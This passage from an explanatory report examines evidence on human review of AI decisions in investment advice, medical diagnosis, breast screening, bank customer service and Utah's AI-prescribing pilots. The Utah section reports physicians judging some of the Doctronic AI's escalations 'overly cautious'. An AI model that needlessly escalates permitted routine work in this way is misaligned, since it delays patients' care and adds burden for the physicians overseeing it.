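Every client had access to a human, so the study can't show how many would have quit a fully automated service. The gap between better and worse advisers could be large even if having an ordinary adviser made no difference. Greig and colleagues also point out that the same skills might matter just as much when humans choose the investments. The Vanguard results may therefore be better evidence about good client service than about trust in automation.

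### French savers who kept the final say

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studied automated advice for French workplace savings plans. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the data. Savers answer questions about their finances and attitude to risk, and the software proposes a mix of the funds their employer offers. If a saver accepts, the software makes the change. When the portfolio later drifts too far from the target, the software emails the saver, who has to log in and give prior approval for a correction.

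The service began in August 2017. By November 2018, employers had made it available to about 647,000 employees. About 190,000 of them started signing up, but only 14,635, or 2.3% of those eligible, subscribed. Letting employees keep the final say wasn't enough to make the service popular, though the subscription fee and people's tendency to ignore their savings plans may also have limited uptake. Amundi didn't offer a fully automated version, so it's unclear whether one would have attracted more people or fewer.

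Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with people who had started to sign up and then declined. Subscribers kept paying attention, logging in 0.28 more times a month, against an average of about once a month. They also moved money between funds more often, and almost all of the increase came from accepting the software's proposals. The share of their savings in equities rose by about 3 percentage points, against an average of 22%.

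Subscribers' annual returns after fees rose by about 2.6 percentage points. To find out why, Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with people who had declined the service but whose portfolios already resembled what the software had proposed. Signing up would have changed little for these people at first, so any difference in returns should come mainly from later adjustments. Subscribers still earned 1.2 points more a year, which suggests that the alerts and corrections produced almost half of the gain.

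People chose whether to subscribe, and those who did may have just decided to take saving seriously and would have changed their behaviour anyway. Bianchi and Brière found similar results when they compared subscribers with people who had shown no interest or whose employers didn't offer the service, but neither check rules this out. The evidence on alerts is stronger. The researchers could work out when people who had declined to subscribe would have received an alert, and the two groups behaved alike in the months before that point and differently afterwards.

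Bianchi and Brière estimated the cost of leaving savers in charge by calculating what subscribers would have earned if the software had made every correction immediately. From September 2017 to June 2021, subscribers earned a total of 12.61%; under full automation, they would have earned 12.85%. Bianchi and Brière give the annual cost as 0.025% in one place and 0.054% in another, which is €9 or €19 a year on the average account of €34,811.

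Results varied widely around the average. One subscriber in 20 did worse than full automation by at least 2.9% a year, while another one in 20 did better by at least 1.3%. Savers adjusted their portfolios after 48% of alerts in ordinary times, but after only 22.5% when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020. When they made a change, they followed the software's proposal about 85% of the time.

In a 2025 Toulouse School of Economics interview, *Do robots make us better investors?*, Bianchi advises regulators that automation works best as a partnership with the investor. The results support a weaker claim, that the average saver would have earned only slightly more with full automation. Bianchi hopes that savers who stay involved will become better investors, but the study didn't test this.

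### What carries over to AI agents

The German AI only predicted defaults, and the American and French software followed set rules for dividing money among funds, so none of these systems was an AI agent like the ones companies are now building. All of them had a very narrow scope, and no one varied it, so the studies can't show whether a scope limit makes customers more willing to use an AI.

Today's agents can also do more of the human's job. A language model could arrange a conversation before markets fall, explain why a portfolio lost money and answer questions at midnight. An agent might keep clients as well as Vanguard's better advisers did if those advisers succeeded because of what they explained, but it might not if clients valued a relationship with a person. The German results support the second explanation, because identical advice was more persuasive when a banker was involved.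 Yang and colleagues think this effect may shrink as AI becomes more accurate.

In the Vanguard study, human advisers helped to keep customers in a service whose central task was already automated. They didn't review the algorithm's trades and couldn't veto them, so the study isn't evidence for prior approval. Human support may raise use without any limit on the AI's autonomy. An insurer could let the home-contents claims agent settle claims by itself and have staff call customers to explain the result. Those calls might retain more customers than having a handler approve payments out of sight, and they wouldn't delay payments, but they also wouldn't prevent wrong ones.

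The German bankers did have a veto, and their customers followed the advice more often even though the bankers hadn't made it more accurate. Higher use is therefore poor evidence that a review is working.

The French results are the most relevant to agents that ask users for permission. Requiring approval cost subscribers little, partly because the software seldom asked for it. Subscribers received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year, and a few days' delay rarely matters to someone saving for retirement. An agent that pays bills or blocks suspicious transfers would need answers far more often, and sometimes within minutes. A customer who is slow to answer could lose much more than €19 a year.

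## What human review adds and what it costs

The German bankers departed from three in ten of the AI's recommendations, but this did not make their advice more accurate. Critics of supervision expect this to be typical, with reviewers discarding good work and raising costs. Researchers have tested people, AI and the two together in hundreds of experiments, so there is plenty of evidence to test this claim.

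### People with AI, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. In over 95% of the combinations, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. This resembles prior approval by a reviewer who is free to change the answer.

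The experiments scored performance differently, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

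If a regulator would never permit the AI to work alone, the relevant comparison is between a human working with the AI and a human working alone, and the combination is a clear improvement. If the regulator is deciding whether to remove the human reviewer, the relevant comparison is between the combination and the AI alone.

The results also depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better alone. In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that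 people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Combining people and AI worked better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, than in choosing among set options. The average for creative tasks was a gain of 0.19, though it rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The average for choices, which would include approving a payment or a prescription, was a loss of 0.27.

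Most of the AI in those experiments was older, non-generative software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 estimate.

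The shortfall has therefore persisted with generative AI. It may be larger with today's models, since peer-reviewed papers describe models that are already out of date, and the earlier results suggest that human involvement lowers performance more as the AI's advantage over people grows.

### An AI that is right 90% of the time

A reviewer may accept an AI's output even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias, or override output that is right. Reviewers who try harder to avoid one of these mistakes will usually make more of the other.

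In-Mind asks how well doctors who correctly diagnose 80% of patients on their own could check DocBot, a hypothetical medical AI that correctly diagnoses 90%. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's.

| | Doctor alone would be right | Doctor alone would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DocBot is right | 720 patients | 180 patients |
| DocBot is wrong | 80 patients | 20 patients |

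Doctors who approve every AI diagnosis get 900 right, and doctors who always substitute their own judgment get 800. Doctors who could always tell whether the AI's diagnosis or their own was right would get 980.

Real doctors fall in between. They can improve on DocBot only in the 80 cases where they are right and it is wrong, and they can do damage in the 180 where it is right and they are wrong. If they overrule DocBot in half of each group, they gain 40 correct diagnoses and lose 90, for a total of 850. To beat DocBot alone, they must overrule it more than 2.25 times as often when they are right as when they are wrong. Doctors who overrule it 75% of the time when right and 25% when wrong gain 60 and lose 45, which brings the total to 915.

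This may overestimate the doctors, because the cases DocBot gets wrong are probably hard for them too. If they would be right about only 40 of DocBot's 100 mistakes but still 80% accurate overall, the required ratio rises from 2.25 to 3.5.

However, the example treats all mistakes as equally bad. If DocBot's mistakes include missed heart attacks, while the doctors' wrong corrections mostly lead to unnecessary blood tests, review could make patients safer even if it reduces the number of correct diagnoses.

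### What doctors do with an AI's advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the DocBot example. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer to each, with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's own accuracy, calculated from the paper's counts, was 87.5%.

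Over 736 answers, the AI was wrong 92 times, and the doctors avoided 31 of those mistakes by keeping their own correct answers. But they ended up with a wrong answer 67 times when the AI was right. In 61 of those cases, they had started with a wrong answer and didn't switch to the AI's correct one.

In 17 cases, doctors gave up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice, which is the false reliance the paper's title warns of. They missed the correct answer by ignoring good advice in more than three times as many cases. But automation bias could be more common under prior approval, where the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation first, because a doctor who has already committed to an answer may be less willing to defer to the AI.

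The experiment used Llama 4 Scout, a model well behind the current leaders. The same system running on GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of such questions correctly, which would leave a reviewer fewer mistakes to catch.

Doctors found the AI's advice more persuasive when a source seemed to support it, whether or not the advice was right. When the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time otherwise. When the AI was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 cases with it. These last two samples are small, but they suggest that a well-argued summary may make a bad recommendation harder to reject. That is a concern for approval queues in which software summarises the case for each action, as it does for Allianz's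 food-spoilage claims.

Other trials have produced a similar ranking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports one with GPT-4 in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials in which AI did improve doctors' performance. In the more recent one, AI helped whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

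These results support Emanuel's side of the argument among American doctors, but they come mostly from written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. Someone has already decided which facts belong in a written case. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is short of breath after crossing the room, but the AI can't take that into account unless someone tells it.

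The value of human review also depends on the reviewer's experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions markedly reduced the improvement. A hospital might assign review to junior doctors to save money, but while they would gain the most from good suggestions, they might struggle to notice bad ones.

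Training may not solve this. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even after training in AI literacy. Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. In one study of colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This is a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. But if the effect is real, a reviewer who starts out 80% accurate may become less accurate.

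### Breast screening in Sweden and Spain

The strongest evidence in favour of keeping people involved comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either standard European screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening, in which an AI first sorted the mammograms by risk. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, one radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the AI also helped them spot suspicious areas.

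Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the AI, though this could be due to chance. In interim results from the first 80,033 women, the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so AI can bring large gains in accuracy and efficiency even when its autonomy is limited. But because no group used AI alone, the trial shows only that adding AI improved on the radiologists' existing practice. It doesn't show whether having radiologists review the mammograms produced better results than AI would have achieved alone.

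Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did make that comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with an AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Keeping the radiologist therefore raised detection by about 6%, although the margins of error overlap. These ratios measure only the cancers found, and a radiologist might also be worth keeping to reduce false alarms.

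*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a looser arrangement that researchers in Spain tested. No human read the exams that the AI classified as low-risk, and two radiologists read each of the others with the AI's support. The researchers applied this strategy and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also increased the number of women called back for further tests by 14.8%, which exceeded the margin the researchers had set in advance.

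The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy found 54 that standard reading missed, and standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Of those 24, 11 were in exams that no radiologist read because the AI had classified them as low risk.

Those 11 cancers give a rough idea of what full review would have added. If workload fell in proportion to the number of exams read, radiologists skipped about 19,900 exams. Had they read them all, they would have found one more cancer for about every 1,800 exams, compared with one for every 158 under standard screening. A screening programme might still decide this was worth paying for. But if radiologists were in short supply, they would probably find more cancers by spending the same hours on women waiting for a scan.

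The Spanish results also make the case against review less clear. Radiologists read every exam that led to a callback, so the extra callbacks came from the supervised part of the system. Seeing what the AI had flagged as suspicious may have made radiologists more cautious.

### A medical AI that waits for a physician

Google tested a much stricter limit on a more capable kind of AI. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. A second AI agent screens each of its messages and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or treatment plan. After the interview, g-AMIE writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads and edits both, consulting the transcript if needed, then either sends the message or asks for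 a follow-up consultation.

This combines a scope limit with prior approval. Because the physician doesn't have to be present for the interview, the patient can talk to the AI at midnight and the physician can review the case in the morning.

Patient actors played out the same 60 scenarios with g-AMIE, with early-career physicians, and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow the same rules as g-AMIE. Supervising physicians reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview. The correct diagnosis came first on the list in 81.7% of g-AMIE's cases, 63.3% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', and 53.3% of the early-career physicians'. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no practice at withholding advice.

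Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could handle about two-thirds more patients in the same hours. This would ease a physician shortage, but much less than an AI that needed no review would.

The reviews added little to g-AMIE's diagnoses. Independent physicians compared each case before and after the supervisor's edits, and found that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Supervisors' edits did tend to improve the human clinicians' work, which fits the pattern that reviewers add more when they know more than whoever they are checking.

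One reason to discount this result is that many edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its explanation for a diagnosis, and the independent physicians may have marked notes down for lacking it. Another is that the supervisors couldn't question the patient themselves, which they said they wanted to do.

However, Vedadi and colleagues found that supervisors consistently corrected invented facts. About one in eight of g-AMIE's write-ups contained something that didn't match the interview, roughly the same rate as in the clinicians' write-ups. A supervisor can check a symptom in the write-up against the transcript but has no comparable way to check a diagnosis. Reviewers of the home-contents claims agent might likewise be good at noticing that it had misread an invoice but poor at judging whether a plausible story was fraud.

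### What review costs a bank

McKinsey estimates that oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The estimate deserves some caution because McKinsey advises companies on deploying AI, and it attributes its cost figures to its own analysis without saying how many banks that analysis covered. The fact that newspapers and a later McKinsey paper have repeated the estimate doesn't make it more reliable.

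A bank that reviewed 10% of cases instead of all of them would save a lot, though the amount depends on the estimate's assumptions. Suppose a typical task has variable costs of $1.00: 72.5 cents for oversight, 22.5 cents for tokens (the units AI companies use to charge for computation) and 5 cents for everything else. If the 72.5 cents covers checking every task, cutting reviews to 10% reduces oversight to about 7 cents and the total to about 35 cents.

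McKinsey may not have assumed that staff check everything, though. In the same article, it expects experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If the 72.5 cents for oversight covers only that share, checking everything would cost far more.

| Share of tasks reviewed in McKinsey's estimate | Cost per task if staff review all | Cost per task if staff review 10% | Saving |
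|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.35 | 65% |
| 20% | $3.90 | $0.64 | 84% |
| 10% | $7.53 | $1.00 | 87% |

The last row is the most relevant to the wider argument because oversight is still the bank's largest variable cost after it has made the saving. The savings would be smaller if the bank chose the hardest 10% of tasks for review. If those took three times as long to check, the saving in the first row would fall from 65% to 51%.

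Oversight's share of the cost may shrink because spending on tokens rises. Banks' spending on tokens could reach 20% of their total labour costs because agents that communicate with each other use tokens quickly, according to a McKinsey report described in Bautzer's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*. If tokens cost three times as much per task and oversight cost the same, oversight's share would drop from 72.5% to 50%, but the bank would save no money.

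Checking only a sample also lets more mistakes through. ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports that McKinsey recommends sampling as one way to cut costs, but urges care in regulated banking functions. One bank in its report set a minimum accuracy of 80% for the AI it used to take on new customers. At that accuracy, the bank could use a random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong, but not to make the service safe. If the AI were wrong 20% of the time and flawless reviewers checked a random 10% of its work, 18% of all cases would still go out with a mistake.

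Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how likely the case is to contain a mistake. A review pays for itself if

e × d × L > t + (1 − e) × o × M

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an uncaught error, t is the cost of the reviewer's time, o is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrules, and M is the loss from a wrong overruling.

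Suppose a handler spends four minutes reviewing a claim, which costs the insurer $3. The handler catches half of the claims agent's errors, which cost $200 each, and overrules 1% of its correct decisions, which costs $50 each time. If the agent errs on 2% of claims, the average review prevents $2.00 of losses and costs $3.49. If the insurer can identify a group of claims in which the agent errs 20% of the time, the average review in that group prevents $20 of losses and costs $3.40. Review breaks even when the agent errs on about 3.5% of claims.

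By this calculation, requiring a person to approve every small claim wastes money once the agent is fairly accurate. For a prescription, L could be a patient's life, so review would be worthwhile at a much lower error rate, as long as the reviewer didn't introduce equally serious errors.

### Making review deserve the trust it creates

A human reviewer tends to make people more willing to accept an AI, as most of the survey experiments and the German bank's customers showed. If reviewers catch few mistakes, some of that trust is unearned. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued more broadly in a 2022 article that people often can't do the oversight that policies require of them, and that these policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. For example, an agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing to the official who signs off on it.

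Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment avoided only a third of the AI's mistakes, so a patient told that "a doctor checks every answer" would probably expect too much. But catching a third of mistakes is still useful, and the supervisors in Google's study reliably removed invented facts. The Swedish screening system also deserved more trust than the one it replaced.

In-Mind adds that accuracy is only one reason people like having a human involved. They may also assume that the person can explain the decision, listen to their side of the story or take the blame. Each of these can be true or false regardless of how many errors the reviewer catches. Even if a claims handler never improves the agent's average accuracy, a customer's trust is partly earned if the handler can pay more than the agent recommended after the customer explains what happened, but not if the handler can only click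 "approve".

Green would require institutions to show that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. In-Mind prefers to improve the oversight. It calls the EU AI Act's requirement "at best, empirically naïve" and recommends that organisations first decide whether the reviewer is there to catch errors, explain decisions or let people contest them, then design the software, training and working conditions for that purpose. It also warns against treating the reviewer as the last defence against every risk that engineers failed to remove.

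The two proposals complement each other because an institution that must prove its reviewers are effective has a reason to design their job well. Wei You Pan, writing in The Business Times, asks banks for similar evidence on whether each human checkpoint catches serious problems or only adds delay. Pan would still allow a checkpoint that rarely changes anything if the bank needs it for audit or accountability.

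A promising design gives people and AI different parts of the work instead of having a person redo the AI's. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations that divided the work performed better than other combinations, relative to the better of the person or the AI alone. That finding is exploratory, because the experiments may have differed in other ways. The Swedish trial used such a division: the AI determined how much human attention each mammogram needed, and radiologists decided whether to call the woman back.

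An insurer could test its own reviewers fairly cheaply. Suppose the claims agent flags 2,000 payments that would be easy to correct later. The insurer sends a random half to handlers for approval, lets the agent pay the other half, and has an expert audit both groups. If the auditor finds 70 errors in the unreviewed half and 40 in the reviewed half, the handlers prevented about 30. They spent about 67 hours on the reviews at four minutes a claim, or a little over two hours per error prevented.

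## Utah's staged pilots of AI prescribing

Utah is trying staged autonomy on real patients in its pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms. State officials and the company's chief executive signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025, although it is titled a draft.

The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The signed list has 192 entries, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants and birth control.

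A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it refers the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

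### Patients, prescriptions and drug groups

The signed agreement sets the pilot's stages by number of patients. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts describe different rules from the signed one. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published in January 2026, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and the AI would then handle that class alone. The Utah Office of AI Policy partly explains the difference in its FAQ. The pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately once it reaches 250.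 The Office doesn't date the change. Even the old rule, as the Office describes it, differs from the signed one, which counts patients rather than prescriptions, so someone who renews three drugs counts once instead of three times.

Accounts of the second phase also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to check them all. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is closer to the agreement. It says that clinicians review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them and that random sampling starts only in phase three. The difference matters for safety because a 10% sample would miss most mistakes.

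### What five months of reviews found

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second physician then reviewed those disputed cases. At least one physician agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals, Fierce Healthcare reports. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows.

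| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the AI's handling of about 85% of all requests. In most of the other 15%, a physician wanted more information or thought the AI had been too careful, so the 15% isn't a rate of dangerous mistakes.

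The 97% figure was calculated in a way that favors agreement, because second physicians saw only the cases in which the first hadn't agreed. Their opinions could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also read the 655 renewals that the first physicians accepted, and had wanted more information on 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 596 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 83%.

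Doctors also disagree with each other, so 100% agreement isn't a realistic target. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's undated slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risks.

All of these reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though. Doctronic benefits if they approve renewals or call escalations overly cautious, since both verdicts support giving the AI more freedom. The state has started an independent review, which matters more than further agreement from the company's physicians would.

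Neither news report gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The 95% confidence interval around the 91% agreement rate would be about 84% to 95% if physicians reviewed 100 recommended renewals, and about 89% to 93% if they reviewed 1,000.

Another weakness is that physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not know about a recent hospital stay if the patient forgot to mention it. A bigger sample wouldn't fix this. Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah Medical Board, raised the problem of omitted medical history at a meeting in May, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

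There is even less evidence about benefits. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence that patients were better off, because officials had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" but gave no numbers.

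### How physician approval kept the pilot running

The pilot began in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review, only about two months after the signing. The Utah Department of Commerce's January 6 announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described it as an evaluation of "autonomous AI", although a physician was still approving every renewal.

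On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also objected to treating renewals as routine, arguing that a clinician should use each one to look for side effects and new drug interactions and to check whether the dose is still right.

The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. It said the pilot was in phase one, so a licensed physician was reviewing every decision and patients were getting the normal standard of care. This is the most direct evidence from Utah that limiting an AI's autonomy can protect its permission to operate. The state couldn't have defended an unsupervised AI this way, and the five-month results weren't yet available to use instead. But the board only advises the state, which might also have refused to suspend an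 unsupervised pilot.

Physician approval didn't satisfy the board. On May 21, after officials explained the safeguards and the changes they had made, the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter. They also voted for a joint meeting with the AI office. Several of their complaints were about how the state had launched the pilot, which more supervision could not fix.

The state's defence also made the move to phase two more consequential, because its main argument against suspension would no longer hold then. The American College of Physicians (ACP) has urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. Public Citizen likewise told the AI office in May that renewals aren't a low-risk administrative task. The limit helped the pilot survive, but it may have become more controversial to remove as a result.

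### Why phase one lasted so long

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch. This is the latest dated report of its phase. The pilot's 12-month term ended in October 2026 unless the state extended it.

The state doesn't give a particular cause for the delay in its FAQ, but the rule about medication groups is a likely one. The signed drug list sorts medicines into nine classes. If those are the groups, Doctronic needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, rather than 250, to move all of them to phase two. The classes also vary widely in size, with about 40 entries for heart and blood-pressure conditions but only five for preventing blood clots.

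Suppose patients renew 300 prescriptions a month, of which 40% are for heart drugs and 2% are for clot-preventing drugs. In just over two months, the heart drugs would reach the 250 renewals needed to leave phase one. The clot-preventing drugs, at six renewals a month, would take three and a half years. The state can extend a pilot to three years at most, so the pilot would end before that group left phase one.

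The rule still has a good safety case. Without separate counts for each group, the AI could qualify to handle drugs that can cause serious bleeding mostly by getting easy blood-pressure renewals right. With the same mix of drugs, the first 250 prescriptions overall would include only five for preventing clots. Even if all five were correct, the true error rate for those drugs could be as high as 45%.

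Besides meeting its volume quota, a pilot needs approval from the Utah Office of AI Policy to move to phase two. The office says in its FAQ that pilots normally have to reach a numeric agreement rate. Doctronic's signed agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no number, so the company could meet its quota without knowing whether 91% was good enough. The independent review and the dispute with the board may also have made officials more cautious.

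A long first phase is expensive for Doctronic, which charged $4 per renewal at launch. If a physician costs $150 an hour, that fee pays for 96 seconds of review, with nothing left for the rest of the service. The company must either lose money on careful reviews or have its physicians work very fast. Doctronic might accept a loss for a few months to earn more autonomy, but a company that expected the first phase to last for years might not apply.

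### Health records the AI may not see

The dispute also led Utah to consider adding limits. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but doesn't reliably include lab results, blood-pressure readings or new diagnoses. In its May 6 *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked whether the AI should renew a drug only when it could retrieve the patient's full health record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.

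They decided against a strict rule because it could exclude many of the people the service would help most. By one estimate they cite, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. They recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take the appointment, and note why any decline.

The officials also compared the AI with ordinary practice. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or of the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at each patient. Requiring full records would hold the AI to a higher standard than either practice.

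The comparison is fair, but the memo acknowledges its limits. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may know their history, and a full record matters most for long-term conditions. The officials also argued that a strict rule would add little safety because physicians were reviewing every renewal in phase one. That reason no longer applies in phase two, so they would need to revisit the question before letting the AI send renewals by itself.

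They were stricter about particular drugs. They proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the FAQ confirms that it has come off the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. They also proposed requiring the AI to ask about bleeding before it renews certain blood thinners. Patients on those blood thinners would need a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that. Such visits protect patients, but they also use appointments that the AI was supposed to save.

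The memo also proposed deleting the malpractice waiver in Doctronic's terms of service and lifting a cap on damages for renewal decisions. The cap was $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

### Nolla and Legion

Nolla Health began a second kind of pilot on October 5, 2026. Its AI can start a treatment, which Doctronic's can't, but only for adults with mild to moderate acne. The patient photographs their face and answers health questions, and the software scores the acne and picks a treatment. It can choose only among preapproved pathways, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The options are eight creams and gels. The pilot excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system, among others, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

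Utah has therefore given Nolla's AI more authority over a much smaller range of drugs. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Wrongly prescribing an acne cream usually does less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner, which helps explain why the state accepted a shorter first stage.

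A third company, Legion Health, has permission to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compares Legion Health's thresholds with Doctronic's.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Start and renew eight acne drugs |
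| Physician approves first | 250 prescriptions in each group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physician reviews all afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 400 or 500 patients |
| Then | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | A regular sample |
| Agreement required | No number in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | No number in press reports |

Accounts of Nolla's later stages differ. HealthDay reports a second stage of 400 patients with weekly reviews, followed by monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology reports a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews, followed by weekly samples. The patient numbers would match if the 500 included the first 100 patients.

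Under Legion's strict thresholds, physicians can disagree with the AI at most four times in the first 250 requests and at most nine times in the next 1,000. Neither Doctronic's 91% figure nor its 97% figure would meet the first threshold. Nor would the 96% agreement that Nolla claims from its earlier cases, if the companies measured agreement in the same way.

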